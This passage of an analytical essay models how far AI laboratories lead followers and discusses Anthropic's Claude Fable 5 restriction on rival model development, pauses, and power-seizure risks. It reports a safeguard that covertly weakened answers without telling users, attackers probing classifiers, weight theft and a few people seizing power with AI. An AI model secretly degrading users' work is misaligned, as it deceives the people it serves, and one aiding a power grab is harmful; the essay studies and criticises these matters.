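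Epoch AI cites a finding from other industries that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms with similar technology increase their research by 10%. That is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't suggest that spillovers can replace nine tenths of a company's computing power. The comparison is also rough, because market value is very different from model capability.

The remaining way is distillation, which does favour the follower because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival that only has access to a commercial service usually has to make do with the finished text. DeepSeek tested how much ability R1 could pass on to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

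| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of it on AIME, so estimates of how much compute distillation saves depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It trusts broader comparisons more. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though other improvements also contributed. People comparing answers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only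 about 56% of the time.

From such evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, but probably not by a factor of ten. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. To reason well in many settings, a model also seems to need reinforcement learning on its own attempts, not just a teacher's text, so the follower still has to build the training environments and pay for the computing. A leader can also refuse to sell access to its best model.

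### How large the gap is

A tenfold disadvantage in computing power need not mean that a follower is many years behind. Suppose that distillation makes up for a factor of 4, leaving a disadvantage of 2.5. OpenAI's spending on computing grew 3.7 times a year in Ho and Whitfill's data, and training efficiency grew 3 times a year, which together make about 11 times. At that rate, a leader gains a factor of 10 in

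$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 11.1} \approx 0.96\ \text{years}$$

or about eleven and a half months, and a factor of 2.5 in under five months. The calculation is crude because spending on computing is not the same as computation used in training. But it shows how the follower can stay within months of the leader without ever closing the gap in computing power.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. In April it found that the capability gap had not changed much, which it tentatively attributed to a fairly stable gap in computing power. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, said that the gap might be widening. As of December 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the strongest American ones.

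Followers may find it harder to catch up over the next few years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap in computing power will narrow much within two or three years, though Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips, and China may eventually make enough of its own. The leaders can also run more copies of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the computing gap stayed the same.

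### A model of the gap

To see what happens when the leader accelerates, measure the gap $G$ in months of progress at the old pace. Let $v_L$ be the leader's pace and $v_F$ the pace of the follower's own research, with 1 meaning the old pace. Suppose that each month the follower also recovers a fraction $k$ of the gap by copying. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (v_L - v_F) - kG$$

If $k$ is above zero, the gap eventually settles at $(v_L - v_F)/k$, where the follower recovers as much each month as the leader gains. If the follower starts 6 months behind, the results are:

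| Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | $k$ | Gap after a year | Gap in the long run | Calendar delay after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 months | Grows without limit | 9 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1/12 | 9.8 months | 12 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The last column is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A leader moving at twice the old pace covers 6 months of old progress in 3, so the calendar delay is half the gap. In the second row, the follower's delay has shrunk from 6 months to 4.9, so a chart of release dates would show it catching up even though it has fallen further behind in capability.

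If $k$ is 1/6, a follower closes about half of any gap in four months, roughly the time between o1 and R1. The value 1/6 isn't an estimate, because we can't tell from one successful copy how often rivals fail to copy other things.

The table also assumes that the follower's own research used to match the leader's pace. If this were true and $k$ were above zero, the gap would have been closing all along. Suppose instead that the gap had been stable at 6 months with $k$ at 1/12. The follower's own research must then have run at half the leader's pace, with copying making up the rest. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows towards 18 months, not 12. If both double the pace of their own research, the gap grows towards 12 months of progress at the old pace, which is still a delay of 6 calendar months. That delay falls to 3 months only if copying also doubles in speed.

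Shared outside work reduces the leader's advantage. If the laboratory in the earlier example doubles its own research while the outside contribution stays the same, its yearly progress rises from 10 units to 17, or 1.7 times the old pace. Without any copying, the gap after a year would be 14.4 months rather than 18.

METR's ratios, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together, allow a rough check with real data. If both started from the same pace, the gap between Anthropic and the average developer would widen by half a month every month. This calculation omits $k$ because the measured paces already include whatever the companies copied from one another. The result is weak evidence that anyone is pulling away, since the difference between the ratios may come from how METR measured progress.

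### Building on the leader's own model

Whitfill, whose work on returns to research appeared in the last section, has pointed out a different way for a follower to benefit. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to help train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to help train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9. It would take the lead having spent far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

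A follower that distils GPT-8 gets a model at best about as good, whereas one that uses GPT-8 as a researcher might get something better. In the model of the gap, distillation raises $k$ and using the AI as a researcher raises $v_F$. If the leader sold its best AI researcher to everyone at once, they might all double their pace, and the leader's only gain over the others would be revenue.

Readers replied that the leader would keep its best model for itself, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected the same. The leader could sell weaker general models, strong models limited to narrow tasks, or only the things its AIs produce. It could also ration access, since running enough AI researchers to matter takes a great deal of computing power. Anthropic tried a more selective approach in 2026, when it limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for building rival models. Another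 reply was that someone might steal the model's parameters, also called its weights, and run it without permission, which would hurt the leader.

Even a short delay before release can widen the leader's gap, and the same delay adds more as models improve. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months, at twice the old pace, before rivals can buy it. Without copying, the gap grows from 6 months to 9 and then stays there, since both sides now have the same tool. If the next model allows four times the old pace, another three-month delay adds 6 months to the gap, because rivals are still working at twice the old pace. A third model, at eight times the old pace, adds 12, for a total gap of 27 months.

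Whitfill's rival would need its own chips, training data and code for large runs, as well as access to GPT-8. GPT-8 might write much of the code, but the rival couldn't necessarily use it to learn how OpenAI had trained it, because developers don't have to include their own research records in the training data. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would also run fewer copies of the model and test fewer of their ideas. Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest for a rival that is nearly level with the leader and has enough chips to use the access it buys.

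### If the leader becomes much faster

The scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and assumes that OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind, which is close to the delays measured so far. A lead of that length now looks like one model generation. But if OpenBrain's research runs at ten times the old pace for the whole of that lead, the lead would equal 30 to 90 months of progress at the old pace.

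Followers might not be able to copy the leader fast enough to keep up. In the model of the gap, a follower that stays at the old pace while the leader moves ten times as fast ends up 54 months behind, even with $k$ at 1/6. To hold that position, it must copy 9 months' worth of progress at the old pace every month. Human researchers could hardly understand new methods that quickly, and a three-month training run would be out of date before it finished. Stealing or distilling the finished model would be faster, because the follower wouldn't have to repeat the steps that led to it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027.

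Automation could make secrets easier to keep. A laboratory that had replaced its research staff with AIs would have few people left who could take its ideas to a rival, and the AIs could not leave to work for one. But anyone who stole the AIs' weights would have a copy of the entire research staff.

Forethought argues that a large lead could be dangerous because it might let a few people seize power. Generals and executives have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. AI workers could remove this check. If one company or government also had exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy, the rest of the world might be unable to resist it. A company could get into this position without automating the whole field, but its lead would have to be large enough and last long enough for it to use the advantage.

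How long a lead is enough depends on what the AI has to do. A few months might be long enough to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, but building factories or weapons takes longer, and rivals might catch up in the meantime. Hanson similarly argued in 2008 that if an AI's jump took two years and others noticed it after one, they would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but has been done.

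## Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 to build rival models

A company can sell its best model and still try to stop rivals from using it for AI research. Anthropic tried this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has additional safeguards. Most of these concern dangerous subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. One, which was hidden from users, made the model less useful for building competing models. Anthropic stopped hiding this restriction a day later but kept it in place.

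### What Anthropic announced and what it changed

Anthropic described the restriction on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and risks. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development", such as building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training on many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes it in full.

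Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When a request about hacking, biology or distillation triggers one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to keep answering requests about AI development, but less well and without notifying the user. It would have weakened the answers by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal signals in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. The blog post that launched Fable 5 listed the other three subjects but not AI development.

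The secrecy was meant to make the safeguards harder to evade. Some attackers try many versions of a prompt and build on those that get through, so a notice that the classifier was triggered helps them. A visible classifier has to block more harmless requests to be as hard to evade as a hidden one. Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and that this let it release the model sooner.

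But users could not report mistakes they couldn't see, and researchers whose work fell near the boundary of the restriction could not tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a hidden restriction on 0.03% of requests does more harm than a visible one on 0.3% if it makes far more users suspect sabotage. Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best model for his own work. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies.

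On 10 June Anthropic apologised and announced a new version of the safeguard:

| | As released on 9 June | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Frontier LLM development | The same |
| Response in Anthropic's apps | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Response to developers' own programs | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | A refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback model |
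| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
| Harmless requests caught | Very few expected | More, until the classifiers improve |

The revised passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) no longer includes the 0.03% estimate. An Anthropic help page that covers both Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 still lists the restriction. The company charges for requests it refuses on these grounds, to discourage probing.

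### How far automation spreads

Fable 5 cannot automate a laboratory. After extensive internal use before release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. METR also thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

The same restriction on a more capable model could affect how far automation spreads. Suppose a future Claude could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff. If Anthropic sold it without limits, other laboratories with enough chips could replace much of their staff too. If Anthropic kept it from them, its own research might be fully automated while OpenAI and DeepSeek still needed human researchers. Knowing when AI will be able to do the work is therefore not enough to predict how many laboratories will be able to use it.

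Anthropic aimed the restriction at developers of frontier models and expected it not to affect most other AI research. This would help a company that depends on outside research, because universities and open-source projects would become more productive with Fable 5 and Anthropic could use what they published, though its rivals could too.

The line is hard to draw in practice because the classifiers look for topics, and the same topic can come up in a rival's work or a volunteer's. Anthropic lists infrastructure for training on many machines as an example of restricted work, but PyTorch, which Anthropic uses, also includes such infrastructure. A restriction that slowed PyTorch's maintainers would therefore slow Anthropic a little too. A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning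 paper. The reader said the quality of the work was still high and only the notice revealed the switch.

### Anthropic's reasons and Howard's objection

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up AI development overall, and in particular about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they would not stop the developers most willing to break them. After the reversal, Anthropic also cited national security. It told Fortune that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that foreign adversaries should not use Claude to catch up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

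Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had this backwards. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the best model should bar itself from using that model for frontier research but let all the others use it. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that a leading laboratory that does should start by restricting itself.

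To compare the two policies, suppose that there are two laboratories, that the follower is 6 months behind, and that the leader's model doubles the pace of any laboratory that uses it for research. Neither copies the other. Progress and the gap are in months at the old pace:

| Who uses the model for research | Progress of the frontier in six months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 months | 6 months |
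| Only the leader (Anthropic's policy) | 12 months | 12 months |
| Only the follower (Howard's proposal) | 6 months | None |
| Neither | 6 months | 6 months |

Anthropic's policy doubles the gap between the leader and its rivals but doesn't slow the frontier, because the leader sets the frontier's pace. It therefore does little about the first worry, the overall speed of AI development. It could help indirectly if the larger gap made the leader feel safe enough to slow down, but Anthropic did not promise to do that.

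The policy makes more sense as a response to the second worry, that developers with weaker safeguards will build dangerous systems, because it delays those developers. But it applies to every rival, including careful ones. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for fuller access to its models' cybersecurity and biology abilities. A similar scheme for AI developers with good safeguards would fit the policy's stated reason better than a rule against all competitors. Mowshowitz thinks commercial and safety motives probably both played a part, and considers it legitimate for a company to keep its product from helping competitors.

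Howard is right about the imbalance of power, since his is the only policy in the table that closes the gap. But he is wrong that the frontier would stand still, because the leader could keep working with people and older models. The follower would catch up after six months. Once it moved ahead, it would have to stop using its best model, but the former leader could use it. If the two kept changing places, each would have the best model half the time, and the frontier would advance at 1.5 times the old pace. With ten evenly matched laboratories, nine could use the best model at any moment, and the pace would be 1.9 times the old one. Howard's rule would therefore slow a contest between two companies much more than one between many.

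His proposal also depends on the leader voluntarily giving up its lead and selling its rivals what they need to overtake it. No company has an obvious reason to agree, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the leader's staff had stopped using the model.

Anthropic treated the effect on its own research differently. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and again judged that the new model had not reached its threshold for risks from automated research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can be useful enough to keep from rivals without doubling anyone's pace. But Anthropic restricted other companies' use of its models for AI development at a lower level of capability than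 the level at which it must take additional precautions in its own AI development.

### What limits the effect of withholding

A rival that can't use Fable 5 loses only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model it can get. This advantage was substantial in June. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other companies' frontier models. But rivals still had Opus 4.8 and their own models, so none had to work without AI.

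The restriction matters least to the strongest rivals. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost about $150 in early July and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses the jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI was speeding up its research with its own new model within two months of the dispute over Fable 5.

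Smaller companies and universities, which can't train such a model, have more to lose. They can run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without Anthropic's classifiers. If these trail the best closed models by about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated for Chinese models, an open model about as good as Fable 5 would appear around January 2027. Restricting any one model therefore preserves a leader's advantage only until open models catch up with it. To keep the advantage longer, the leader has to keep producing better models and restrict each of them.

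Even without restrictions, a leader also has an advantage because its staff can use a model before customers can. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview when the company surveyed them in March 2026. Selected organisations got access in April, but the public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June, more than two months after the survey. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had helped its engineers before release with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

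This delay would remain even if Anthropic dropped its restriction. In the earlier example, three months of exclusive use at twice the old pace put the leader another three months ahead. A safety review before release gives the developer the same kind of advantage if its staff keep using the model while outsiders wait, and the advantage grows with the model's usefulness for research.

Governments can also cut off access to models. US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for part of June, and both had returned by 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). A company that builds its research around another company's model therefore risks losing access to that model for reasons neither company controls.

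### A pause by one laboratory

Five days before the release of Fable 5, Favaro and Clark wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But if one laboratory paused alone, they wrote, "it would change who the front-runner is" without giving governments and the public a shared process for deciding what to do next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had made a similar argument in February, when the company gave up its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. He said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

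This view assumes laboratory-level automation at several companies. Each leading laboratory can automate its research with its own models, or soon will, and none of them needs the one that pauses. The assumption looks reasonable for OpenAI, but it could fail if one laboratory got far enough ahead. Suppose that the leader stops all frontier research. The frontier then stands still until the follower reaches it, which takes

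$$\text{length of the standstill} = \frac{G}{v_F}$$

where $G$ is the gap in months of progress at the old pace and $v_F$ is the follower's pace. A follower 6 months behind that works at twice the old pace catches up in 3 months, so a pause by the leader achieves little. If the follower works at the old pace, the standstill lasts 6 months. In the earlier case of a leader moving ten times as fast as its rivals, the gap grew to 54 months, and a pause at that point would hold the frontier still for four and a half years.

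A restriction like the one on Fable 5 would make a pause by the leader more effective, because it increases $G$ and keeps $v_F$ low. A laboratory that stopped its own research but kept selling its best model to rivals without limits would make its pause less effective. So the better the restriction works, the weaker Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory mainly changes who leads. The argument holds as long as the restriction only modestly slows strong rivals. A large lead would also give the leader more reason not to pause, and the public would have to trust the leader to use the time well.

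Favaro and Clark would prefer a joint pause. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. The laboratories would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark expect Anthropic would join such a pause, but they warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

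A joint pause among laboratories would not stop the whole field, because universities, vendors and open-source projects could continue with the help of open-weight models. In the earlier example, outside work supplied 3 of a laboratory's 10 units of yearly progress. After a one-year pause, a laboratory might have up to 3 units of new methods and software to adopt, and more if AI had sped up the outside work. It would have to test these methods at scale before it could benefit, but it could then quickly make some of the progress that the pause was supposed to delay.
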